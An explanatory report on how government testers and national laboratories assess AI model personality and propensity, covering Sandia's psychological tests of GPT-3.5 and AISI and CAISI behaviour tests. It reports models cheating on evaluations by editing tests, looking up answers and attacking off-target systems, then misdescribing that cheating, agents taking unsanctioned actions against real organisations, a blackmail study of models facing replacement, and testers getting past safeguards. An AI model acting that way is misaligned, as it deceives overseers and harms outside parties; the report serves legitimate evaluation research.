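# Personality and behaviour assessment of AI models by national laboratories and government testers, and what it predicts about deployment

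## What is being assessed, and who in government does it

Personality and behaviour assessment of an AI model is an attempt to describe how the model tends to act, not what it can do. It usually produces a profile, a set of scores that summarises those tendencies. The practice borrows from psychology, where a questionnaire can score a person on a few traits (tendencies that appear across many situations), and from software testing, where an engineer puts a program in a situation and records what it does. Most of the models assessed are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models increasingly run as agents, which use tools and take many steps without a person approving each one.

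An agency deciding whether to let an AI model read its case files and draft letters to the public might receive test scores that rate the model as agreeable, low in neuroticism and seldom deceptive. It would then have to decide how much weight to give those scores. American national security agencies already face a version of this question. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) quotes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that makes them responsible for ensuring that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These requirements are mostly about conduct, so a high score on a chemistry exam would not show that a model meets them. A personality profile might help if repeating the test gives the same result and the profile predicts something outside the test.

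### One model, several characters

A developer makes a chatbot model in two main stages. In the first, a training program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numerical settings, until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. That text comes from many kinds of writers, including novelists, lawyers, technical writers and internet trolls, so the model can continue in any of their styles. It has no settled manner at this point, and if it is given the first half of a furious letter, it will tend to write the rest in the same tone.

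In post-training, the second stage, developers show the model examples of answers they like, collect ratings of its attempts from people or other models, and reward it for success at tasks such as writing code that passes a test. Each round adjusts the model's weights to make the favoured kind of answer more likely. The polite, helpful assistant that most users know comes largely from this stage, which makes the model's other voices less likely to appear, though they may not disappear.

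Whoever deploys the model can write a system prompt, a standing text that the model processes before the user's first message. Two companies using identical weights may use system prompts to create very different characters, such as a terse tax adviser and a flirtatious companion with a name and a backstory. The character that the user meets, called the persona, depends on the weights, the system prompt and the conversation so far. Chance also plays a part, because the software usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers.

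A profile describes a particular version of a model under a particular system prompt, with particular tools, in a particular kind of conversation. If the tester left the system prompt empty, the scores describe a setup that the agency may never run. The scores are also out of date if the developer has since done more post-training. A model could still have a stable character, because post-training might fix some tendencies so firmly that no system prompt changes them. Repeating a measurement shows its reliability, meaning how far it gives the same result each time.

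### Four meanings of "personality"

People who write about the personality of a model can have any of four things in mind.

1. Answers to a self-report inventory, a questionnaire in which the respondent rates statements about itself. The tester gives the model a sentence such as "I worry about things" and a scale from 1 to 5, and adds up the ratings. Many inventories yield scores on the Big Five, the standard human traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.
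2. Style of conversation: whether the model is warm or curt, flatters its users, hedges, makes jokes. Here the evidence is the transcript, and a human reader or a second model does the scoring.
3. Stated preferences, which are what a model says it prefers when a tester asks it directly or makes it choose between descriptions, for instance of two tasks.
4. Propensity, or how often a model does something when it could also do otherwise. A tester measures it by setting up the situation many times and counting.

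In people, self-description and conduct agree to some extent, which is why everyday speech uses one word, "personality", for both. They may not agree in a model, because post-training acts directly on what a model says about itself. A developer could in principle teach a model to describe itself as calm and scrupulous without changing what it does at the fortieth step of a programming job. Training on conduct might also change self-description. Someone therefore has to check how the two are related in a given model. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the property it is named after, and labelling a column of numbers "agreeableness" does not establish it.

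The agency in the example cares most about propensity and less about conversational style, though a rude letter to a pensioner does some small harm. Questionnaire answers and stated preferences are useful to it mainly as quick substitutes for measuring propensity directly. A questionnaire takes minutes, while watching an agent work through several hundred long tasks and reading what it did takes much longer.

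### What a model can do and what it does unasked

Capability is what a model can do when it is asked and tries. An evaluator might test hacking capability by telling a model to break into a practice server, giving it the usual tools and plenty of attempts, and checking whether it gets in.

A second test gives the same model a more routine task, fetching a report from a company's system. The password it has received does not work, and the server has a known security hole. The model can tell the user that the password failed, or it can break in through the hole without being asked. The share of runs in which it breaks in is its propensity to do so in that situation. Two models with equal scores on the first test could score very differently on this one.

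Capability and propensity require different evidence. Capability is the best result a model can reach with any prompt or method the tester can think of, so one clear success establishes it. Propensity is the rate at which a model behaves a certain way in the situations it meets in use, and no number of clean runs proves that the rate is zero. If a model behaves well in all *n* independent runs, the 95% upper bound *p* on its rate of misbehaviour solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. After 300 runs without a break-in, the rate could therefore still be 1%, which would mean about 100 break-ins a day at an agency that runs 10,000 such sessions daily. Even this calculation assumes that the tester's situations resemble the agency's, and that the model does not behave better because it recognises a test.

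Capability limits propensity, since a model that cannot break into a server will not do it unasked either. But many kinds of misconduct require only abilities that every model has. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Any chatbot can write such a message, so a test of ability would have given no warning. In the same article Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, points to a related weakness in older tests, which checked only the end result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake along the way and still book the right flight, so measuring propensity requires examining the steps it took.

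### CAISSI and the American arrangements

The main civilian tester of frontier models (the most capable of their day) in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, under which federal agencies replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order does not change the scope of existing law. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using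 the center's new name by 12 October, so the renaming almost certainly happened within those two weeks.

The centre's remit is mostly about capability. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also develops guidelines and assesses foreign systems. Only the last task comes close to assessing character, since CAISSI is to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems.

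CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, under agreements that gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It reported more than 40 evaluations to date, including some of models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part. Companies differ in what they provide. Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters that month that Anthropic had supplied released and unreleased models along with documentation of known weaknesses, while Microsoft spoke of shared datasets and workflows and did not say which models it would submit.

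Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* explains that this lets the centre see what a model can do without restrictions. Such versions are suitable for testing capability but poorly suited to testing propensity, because the safeguards help shape how the released product behaves. An agency can learn little about the version it would buy from a stripped model's readiness to help with a poison.

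Most of the public results are about security. Two of them concern what a hostile person can make a model do. Rozen and Godoy report that, according to Anthropic, the centre's testers got around the company's safety mechanisms with tricks such as claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. The joint work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, concerned a flaw that could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent could reach.

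Capability tests sometimes also reveal a model's propensities. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it with CAISSI and tested about 30 models, mainly for accuracy. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Scale's researchers also found that models answered most of the questions that the models themselves had flagged as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

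A separate scheme covers hacking. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the framework by 4 August, but more than a month later *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found it still unpublished. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*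 (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its errors.

Testing is voluntary only in a qualified sense. The Congressional Research Service notes that a developer can decline to take part, but also that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can evidently pressure a company when it wants to, though it has not made testing a general condition of release.

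The management upheavals of late 2026 gave CAISSI no power to demand a model. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST took over supervision. In October, reports emerged of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press reported that by 8 November officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. (Scale, not CAISSI, released DualChem.) TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks. Proposals for stronger powers may therefore arrive in early 2027. For outsiders, the halt in publication matters more than the management changes, because they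 cannot check an unpublished evaluation against a model's later conduct.

### The British institute and the weapons laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is a research body with no regulatory powers, and developers voluntarily let it test models before release. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to Associated Press figures. Like CAISI, it works on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It also works on loss of control, in which models act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and this leads directly to the study of propensity.

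Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos are US Department of Energy national laboratories that work mainly on nuclear weapons. They study AI models as research organisations and have no general mandate to vet commercial products. Executive Order 14409 does not name their department among the agencies that design the cyber tests, but CAISSI's remit includes it as one of the centre's partners in developing and conducting evaluations. Under the June memorandum, the Energy Secretary also works with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. Neither arrangement entitles a laboratory to access an unreleased model, so it needs the developer's consent or a place in another organisation's evaluation.

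Most government testing is about capability and security. A smaller part observes what models do without being asked, and personality inventories are a small part of the whole. Sandia was the laboratory that gave these inventories a serious trial, on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that was already open to the public.

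## Sandia's personality tests of GPT-3.5

In the summer of 2023 Ann Speed, a cognitive psychologist at Sandia, gave OpenAI's chatbot a set of psychological tests designed for people. The official record of the resulting paper, *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), lists its sponsors as Sandia's internal research programme and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The study was a small pilot, and no one was using it to decide whether to buy or approve anything.

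In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) considered whether a large language model is a "stochastic parrot", is on its way to an intelligence like ours, or is on its way to one so unlike ours that we would have trouble recognising it. Critics use "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together without understanding them. A person's scores on personality tests barely change over a few weeks, so Speed reasoned that GPT-3.5's scores should also hold steady if it had developed anything like a human personality. She gave it the same tests several times to check.

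### The battery and the sessions

Six of the tests concerned personality.

- The Big Five Inventory scores the five standard traits.
- The Short Dark Triad covers narcissism, psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness) and Machiavellianism, which is a colder and more patient kind of manipulation.
- The Coopersmith inventory measures self-esteem. Eight of its questions serve as a lie scale, to catch people who are flattering themselves.
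- The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding measures how far a person deceives themselves and how far they manage the impression they make on others.
- Need for Cognition measures how much a person enjoys thinking.
- The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2) is a clinical test of 567 true-or-false questions. Speed added it partway through, largely because it has several scales for detecting faked answers.

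The cognitive tasks were recalling lists of 16 words or numbers, solving logic problems and trick puzzles, and completing a word-association test. In that test, the model sees three words, such as "fountain", "baking" and "pop", and must find a fourth that goes with each ("soda").

Speed also dropped several tests, some because their questions made no sense for a chatbot. One was about experiences at school, another about physical thrills and a third about dealing with groups of people.

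Sandia did not allow staff to use language models on its computers at the time, so Speed typed every question by hand into a personal iPad and recorded the answers on a Sandia machine. Each run of the main battery took more than three hours, and the MMPI-2 took another three and a half.

The chatbot often answered personality questions by stating that it was an AI and had no feelings. To get round this, Speed first asked it to "pretend you are not an AI model". GPT-3.5 followed this instruction better than the older GPT-3, which stopped after two or three questions, and GPT-4, which hedged its answers with long explanations. OpenAI also limited GPT-4 to 25 questions every three hours, which is why most of the results concern GPT-3.5.

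| Date in 2023 | Model | What Speed gave it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 June | GPT-3.5 | Main battery, once each day | Completed |
| 9 June | GPT-3.5 | Main battery, then the personality tests again with a negative persona | Completed |
| 12 June | GPT-3.5 | MMPI-2 | Stalled at question 489, finished in a new chat |
| 10 July | GPT-3.5 | Main battery | Completed |
| 10–12 July | GPT-4 | Main battery without the Coopersmith | Completed |
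| 28 July | GPT-3.5 | MMPI-2 again | Abandoned at question 190 |
| 4 August | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | The request to pretend | Both refused |

### Scores that moved, and one that did not

GPT-3.5's word-association scores varied widely between sessions, from two of the 22 puzzles (9%) to ten (45%). GPT-4 solved 50% and 59%. Some of the spread may come from Speed's marking, which gave no credit when the model found the right word but explained it wrongly. For example, it correctly answered "bank" for "river", "note" and "account", but justified this with "notebook". GPT-3.5 made ten such errors in the July session, so it would tend to score worse in sessions where it explained itself more.

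On the other cognitive tasks, it recalled the lists perfectly, but neither model ever solved a logic problem. GPT-3.5 scored between 1.5 and 3.5 out of 5 on the trick puzzles, while GPT-4 scored 4.5 in its one attempt. These results are from 2023 models, and later models perform far better.

The personality scores also varied between sessions. GPT-3.5 scored very low on self-esteem in every session except the ordinary one on 9 June, when it scored near the top of the average band. It also failed the lie scale that day, agreeing with four of the eight lie questions. Under the test's rules, a person who agrees with three or more should retake the test and try to be more honest. GPT-3.5 agreed with three on 10 July, and Speed did not have it retake the test either time.

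GPT-3.5 scored high on impression management and low on self-deception. Its impression management scores were not highest in the sessions where it described itself most favourably. They peaked on 10 July, when its self-esteem score was middling, and were unremarkable on 9 June, when it gave its most favourable Big Five answers.

On the Dark Triad, GPT-3.5 scored below the human average for Machiavellianism, at or below it for psychopathy, and above it for narcissism. Most of its Big Five scores varied considerably between sessions but stayed within the normal range for men, the group Speed used for comparison.

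Neuroticism was the exception, scoring 3.25 on the five-point scale every time for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even when GPT-3.5 was playing an unpleasant character. Individual answers ranged from 1 to 5 and changed between sessions, but their average stayed the same. Speed could not tell whether this was chance. In the standard form of the inventory, eight questions determine this score and three of them are reverse-scored, so answering 4 to every question would also give exactly 3.25. GPT-3.5 did not do that, but a general tendency to agree would bring the average close to 3.25.

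A perfectly repeatable score can still be useless, and this one did not distinguish between two models or between a nice character and a nasty one.

### The MMPI-2 result

The study's most alarming scores came from a single run of the MMPI-2. The test reports T-scores, on which the average person gets 50 and two-thirds of people fall between 40 and 60. Clinicians start to separate patients from everyone else at around 65. GPT-3.5 scored 81 for anxiety and obsessive worry, 83 for paranoia, 85 for hypomania (manic symptoms) and 96 for schizophrenia, more than four and a half standard deviations above the average. Speed wrote that, if the profile was valid, the model showed significant psychopathology.

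GPT-3.5's MMPI-2 profile was probably not valid. One of the test's built-in checks is meant to detect people who answer "true" regardless of the question. According to Speed's own guide to the scales, a score above 80 on this check invalidates the whole profile. GPT-3.5 answered "true" to 77% of the questions and scored 120, the highest possible score.

Speed acknowledged that this made the results "possibly questionable", but interpreted them anyway because other checks suggested that the model was not answering at random. But someone who says yes to nearly everything answers consistently, and would pass a check for random answers even though their profile was worthless. The MMPI-2's scoring gives such a person high scores on paranoia, schizophrenia, hypomania and anxious worry, and low scores on hysteria and defensiveness, which is the pattern GPT-3.5 produced.

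At question 489, which was about drugs and alcohol, GPT-3.5 stopped pretending and Speed could not persuade it to resume, although it had already answered similar questions. She skipped the question and finished the test in a new chat window, where she had to ask the model to pretend again. The last 78 answers therefore came from a conversation with no record of the first 488. She said herself that this might be a reason to discard the result.

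Many of the questions are also about the body. Speed dropped the thrill-seeking test because it dealt with physical risks, but she kept the MMPI-2, in which a low hysteria score means the respondent has few health complaints. Such a score is hard to interpret for a chatbot.

The other tests also support the diagnosis only weakly. Speed noted that experimental psychologists trust a finding when different methods repeatedly produce it. She saw some agreement here, since the low self-esteem and the neuroticism score fitted the anxiety on the MMPI-2. But the neuroticism score was only slightly above the human average, and it was the only score that never changed. GPT-3.5 also came out as fairly outgoing and agreeable on the Big Five test, but as withdrawn and suspicious on the MMPI-2. Speed attributed this contradiction to the model's non-human variability. A simpler explanation is that at least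 one of the two tests was not measuring what its name suggests.

Speed expected that a second MMPI-2 would still look pathological overall. She never got to find out.

### How the test stopped working

When she tried the MMPI-2 again on 28 July, GPT-3.5 stopped pretending to be human and began to refuse on ethical grounds. She gave up at question 190. A week later, GPT-4 refused the opening request, replying that it "cannot and should not pretend to be a human being". It refused again when she had it generate a second answer, and GPT-3.5 responded in much the same way.

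Speed took this to mean that OpenAI had restricted the models. She had no statement from the company to confirm it, but an update is by far the most likely explanation. A single refusal would be weak evidence, since GPT-3.5 had also refused in June and then continued in a new window. By August, however, two models were refusing a request that GPT-3.5 had accepted throughout June, and they refused at the first message rather than hours into a session.

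If so, a developer can make a test unusable without intending to. OpenAI presumably wanted its chatbots to be honest about being machines, a reasonable aim, but the update also meant that nobody could repeat Speed's procedure to see whether the models' scores had changed. An agency that relied on a test like this to monitor a model would have lost it just when the model changed.

### The character who answered the questions

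Even in the completed sessions, the scores describe a fictional character, because Speed asked GPT-3.5 to play a human and then gave that human the questionnaires. A couple of times, GPT-3.5's responses stated that it had made up a persona with positive traits, and at other times that it was answering as it thought a person would. Both explanations are consistent with the scores describing a character, though a model's account of how it arrived at an answer is not reliable evidence.

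The character also changed between sessions. One Coopersmith question asks whether the respondent has ever wished to be the opposite sex, so Speed first asked GPT-3.5 which sex its pretend self was. The answer was male in three sessions and female in two. Two of the three male characters sometimes wished they were not male, while neither female character wished she were not female. Speed listed "possible gender dysphoria" among the model's apparent troubles, but it seems more natural to conclude that each session produced a different invented person.

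Speed's main finding was that GPT-3.5 varied too much to have a human-like personality. The variation was real, but it could have come from the model generating a different character in each session, or from the randomness in how a chatbot picks its words. Speed suggested some possible causes herself, including the lack of a long-term memory and training text by perhaps millions of different writers. She said she could not tell from her data which was right, though her conclusion leaned towards memory. She could have learned more by fixing the character in advance, with a name, an age and a temperament, and running the same test ten times in an afternoon. If the scores had still varied, a change of character could not have been the reason.

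It is also unclear how far GPT-3.5's variation exceeded the small drift normal in people's scores, because Speed judged repeatability by eye and didn't calculate a figure for it. Psychologists usually calculate one by giving a test twice to many people and measuring how closely the two sets of scores agree. Larger studies have since examined the question, including one in which Rish, Dumas and their colleagues collected more than two million responses from 25 open models.

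The second run of 9 June was the closest the study came to an experiment. Speed had been talking to GPT-3.5 about its positive persona, then asked it to build one from negative traits instead. Its self-esteem score fell to 8, well within the low range. Machiavellianism and psychopathy rose to just above the human average, while narcissism, oddly, fell. Its Big Five scores also left the normal range, which had not happened in any ordinary session. This was only one run, but it suggests that a single instruction, of the kind a system prompt can contain, can move the scores further than five weeks of repeated testing did.

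Speed considered whether the tests might have been in GPT-3.5's training data. She thought this a minor worry because many of them are hard to find, and because the model's claims to have seen a puzzle before were unrelated to whether it could solve it. I would not put much weight on either reason. The Big Five Inventory is, by her own account, one of the most widely used tests, and a model often cannot identify what it was trained on.

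### From the scores to the advice

Speed ended by warning against relying too heavily on these models, "especially for critical reasoning, analysis, and decision-making tasks", and she had national security work particularly in mind. This was sensible advice in 2023 because GPT-3.5 failed simple logic problems, gave different answers on different days and confidently made things up. The personality scores add little support, since those failures would be just as worrying in a model that scored high on self-esteem.

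Speed also asked whether such models are safe to use with sensitive or classified information. None of her tests addresses this, and she recorded nothing that any model did outside the test sessions. Linking a paranoia score to the risk of a leak would require recording leaks, or at least attempts to make models leak, and checking whether models with higher scores leaked more often.

Sandia seems to have based its own choices on other factors, such as where its data would go, which a personality questionnaire would not have helped to establish. In May 2024 the laboratory opened a chatbot for its staff that could handle sensitive unclassified questions. AFCEA's *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform* describes the advantage that the questions and answers stay inside Sandia and do not go to companies such as OpenAI.

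In the only case where Speed had a known bad habit to compare with a questionnaire, the questionnaire missed it, a small but discouraging result for predicting conduct this way. She tried a test that asks people how familiar they are with various terms, some of which are fake, such as "choraline", which sounds a bit like chlorine. People who claim to know the fake terms tend to exaggerate their own merits, and she hoped the test would detect a chatbot's tendency to invent facts. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score twice, so she dropped the test, even though the model kept inventing things.

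Speed's reading of the personality scores has the same gap. GPT-3.5 was upbeat and helpful throughout, and nearly always conciliatory when she corrected it, but its scores suggested someone close to a breakdown. Speed concluded that the friendliness hid something unhealthy. However, she observed the friendliness over many hours, while the ill health appeared only in the questionnaires, so the questionnaires could just as easily be wrong. To choose between these readings, a tester would have to find situations in which the supposed illness shows up in the model's behaviour, and Speed did not look for any.

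### The case for removing the safety training

Speed's most ambitious recommendation was that researchers should study the most capable models without safety constraints before release, because she suspected the constraints were only a veneer. By constraints she meant the training that makes a chatbot keep mentioning that it is an AI and refuse to produce hateful text. Nobody knew how this training affected the rest of a model's behaviour. If it only hid a bad tendency, a test of the finished product would miss the tendency, which might come back when somebody found a way round the training.

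This is a good argument about hidden dangers, but an unconstrained version of a model, like those stripped of safeguards that developers give CAISI, is a poor guide to how the finished product will behave. A good test programme would test and compare both versions.

Speed has little evidence of her own from less constrained models. In the winter of 2023 she tried some personality tests on several chatbots that she called "unaligned", which her Sandia colleague Michael Frank had set up. One of them, Samson, scored higher than the other models for narcissism and psychopathy, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia researchers explore capabilities in popular AI models*.

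It is unclear which model Samson was based on. Sandia Lab News describes it as a chatbot based on ChatGPT 3.5, while Speed's later slides list it as GPT-4. The difference matters because she came to treat Samson as showing what the model was like underneath OpenAI's safety training. OpenAI had not published the weights of either model, so whoever gave Samson its character probably did so through instructions or additional training. If so, a high psychopathy score may show only that the instructions worked, much as they had with the negative persona in June.

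### The 2025 restatement

On 8 April 2025 Speed presented the work again to the HPC User Forum, a meeting for users of high-performance computers. The slides, *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2025), report no test sessions later than the winter of 2023, but they state the conclusions more strongly. She had originally said that GPT-3.5 showed significant psychopathology "if this profile is valid". According to the slides, the models would be "horribly mentally ill" if they were human, however much their answers varied. The slides also say that Samson "might be a psychopath", which "should concern everyone", and that safety constraints "only cover up the potential problem".

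The method described in the slides still has the weaknesses of the 2023 sessions. There was still only one complete MMPI-2, and its agreement score was still 120. Speed did add the project's most useful caveat, writing that it was hard to know how the underlying negativity coloured the models' responses, "or if it does". An agency would need to know this before giving the scores any weight.

She was also wary of the study's reliance on comparison with people, and both versions are subtitled "A caution against anthropocentrism". She argued that researchers who look only for human traits may fail to notice an intelligence that has none. The slides treat human performance as a baseline, useful mainly for what the differences might reveal, and recommend looking closely at the kinds of errors a model makes. This seems right to me, and it fits the word-association test better than the MMPI-2. We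 learn something about how GPT-3.5 works when it explains "bank" with "notebook", whereas a T-score of 96 measures how unusual its answers would be among Americans of the 1980s, on whom the publisher standardised the test.

Ann Speed's plans for further work included testing newer models, comparing approaches to safety and examining the training data. She does not seem to have published any of this work. Her staff page, Sandia National Laboratories' *Ann Speed*, lists several versions of this study from 2023 and 2024 but no other study on language models. The list leaves out the 2025 talk, so it may be incomplete.

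### Other national laboratories

A limited search found no other national laboratory that had given personality inventories to a language model, though it could have missed something, particularly an internal report. The work it found is mostly about whether the models are good at science and whether their answers can be trusted.

*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) reports that fourteen teams at Oak Ridge tried language models on problems in fusion and fission research. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes "AI jam sessions" at which hundreds of scientists from several laboratories, including Argonne and Pacific Northwest, tested the latest models on the same day. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports research on how far people can rely on a model's answers. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large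 Language Models*, by Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues at Idaho (2025), deals with measuring uncertainty in models for the nuclear industry.

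## Behaviour tests by government institutes and laboratories

Unlike Speed, the UK AI Security Institute and, to a lesser extent, its American counterpart give a model a task, leave it room to misbehave, and count how often it does. They obtained several of their results while testing for capability rather than misconduct.

### The steps of a propensity test

The tester starts with an ordinary task, such as repairing a bug or, in many of AISI's tests, finding a secret string of characters inside a practice network. The model usually works on a sealed-off virtual computer with files, a command line and sometimes an internet connection. A program passes the model's commands to this computer and returns the results until the model finishes or its budget runs out. The program also saves a transcript of every command and any reasoning the model wrote.

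The test environment contains an opportunity to misbehave that nobody has asked the model to take. For example, the practice network might connect to machines that are off limits, or the answer might be on a public website. The equipment can be the same as in a capability test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a capability test in which AISI told two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, to take control of a simulated company's research systems, and they did so in every completed run.

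A test should also leave the model an honest way to succeed. Otherwise the model can only misbehave or fail, and its rate of misbehaviour in the test won't predict the rate in ordinary work. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers an argument, in which AISI's criticism of such tests played a part, about a study by Anthropic researchers where models facing replacement resorted to blackmail. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, described closing off a model's options until the harmful one was the best left, but pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. That seems a fair defence of the claim that models will sometimes resort to blackmail, but it doesn't help estimate how often they will.

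Because chance affects each answer, the tester repeats the task many times and then needs a rule for deciding which transcripts contain misconduct, which involves judgement. In one case OpenAI describes, its model GPT-5.6 Sol made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code meant for the practice network. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system used it. AISI still counted the action as unsanctioned, because it involved real services outside the boundary of the test and the task did not require it. Under a rule that counted only actual harm, the run would not have been classed as misconduct.

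Reading hundreds of long transcripts is slow for people, so testers often have a second language model read them first. AISI revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how often it missed cheating by running it on cases staff had already found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so its counts are lower bounds.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in AISI's hacking tasks, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model, so GPT-5.4 cheated in about 67 runs. The standard error of a rate *p* over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.6 percentage points here, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 17%.

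This formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a few badly designed tasks account for most of the cheating, the 475 runs provide less information than 475 independent runs would, and the true range is wider. NIST AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of such tests, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a model to analyse their results. One benefit is that readers can see assumptions like this one.

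### What models say when asked whether they cheated

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. All five models in the study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated some of the time. They searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the test software for the answer. AISI also tried asking the models whether they had broken the rules, which would be a much easier way to detect cheating.

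When AISI asked about the cheating, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said it was permitted. AISI notes that some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules, which seems plausible because the task itself was to break into systems. Either way, an agency cannot tell from a model's answer whether it stayed within bounds.

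A questionnaire item such as "I follow rules" is, if anything, harder to answer accurately, because it requires the model to summarise its conduct in general, whereas AISI asked about particular actions the model had recently taken. Errors about those actions do not prove that the summary is also wrong, but they are a reason to trust it less.

The written reasoning was not much more reliable. The models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the relevant step, because it decides how much to write. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

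AISI found no clear connection between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. It concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. A buyer therefore cannot infer a model's conduct from its capability ranking and has to have that conduct measured separately.

### CAISI's search through its old transcripts

The American centre had looked into cheating some months earlier, when it was still called CAISI. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the centre built a tool to read transcripts and ran it on records of past evaluations. Staff then checked each successful case the tool found.

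| Test | What some models did | Share of transcripts solved this way, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) | Looked up the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software bugs) | Read the repair in a newer version of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code that only satisfied the tests | 0.2% |
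| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the target by brute force and left the flaw unused | 4.8% |

These percentages pool many models, which hides the differences between them. The tool found five repairs that only satisfied the tests, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks and so had a rate of 1%. On CVE-Bench, by contrast, the cases came from several models but the same few faulty tasks, which suggests that the cause lies at least as much in the tasks as in the models.

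The table also covers only cheating that worked. According to CAISI, models tried to cheat much more often. All 14 models in its Cybench comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of these guesses succeeded. On SWE-bench, o4-mini edited the test files eight times, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the files before grading.

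CAISI wanted to know whether cheating had distorted its scores, and only successful cheating matters for that purpose. Someone assessing a model's character should care more about attempts, since a failed attempt shows the same tendency. But counting attempts requires a sound definition of cheating. Editing the tests looks like misconduct to anyone, but many honest exam candidates guess answers when time runs short.

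AISI's 14.1% and CAISI's 0.3% are compatible because they measure different things. AISI counted attempts at anything out of bounds, while CAISI counted correct solutions that a model had reached illegitimately, on other tasks and with mostly older models. CAISI also warned against treating its figures as an absolute claim about any model, partly because it had collected the transcripts for other purposes, and the models and number of runs varied between tests.

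### The runs on the live internet

AISI made its most serious finding during a test that was not designed to detect misconduct. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July. Staff investigated and found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs.

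AISI had lifted two of the usual restraints. It left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. It also did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for the task, because it thought models with alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its makers intend) did not need such instructions.

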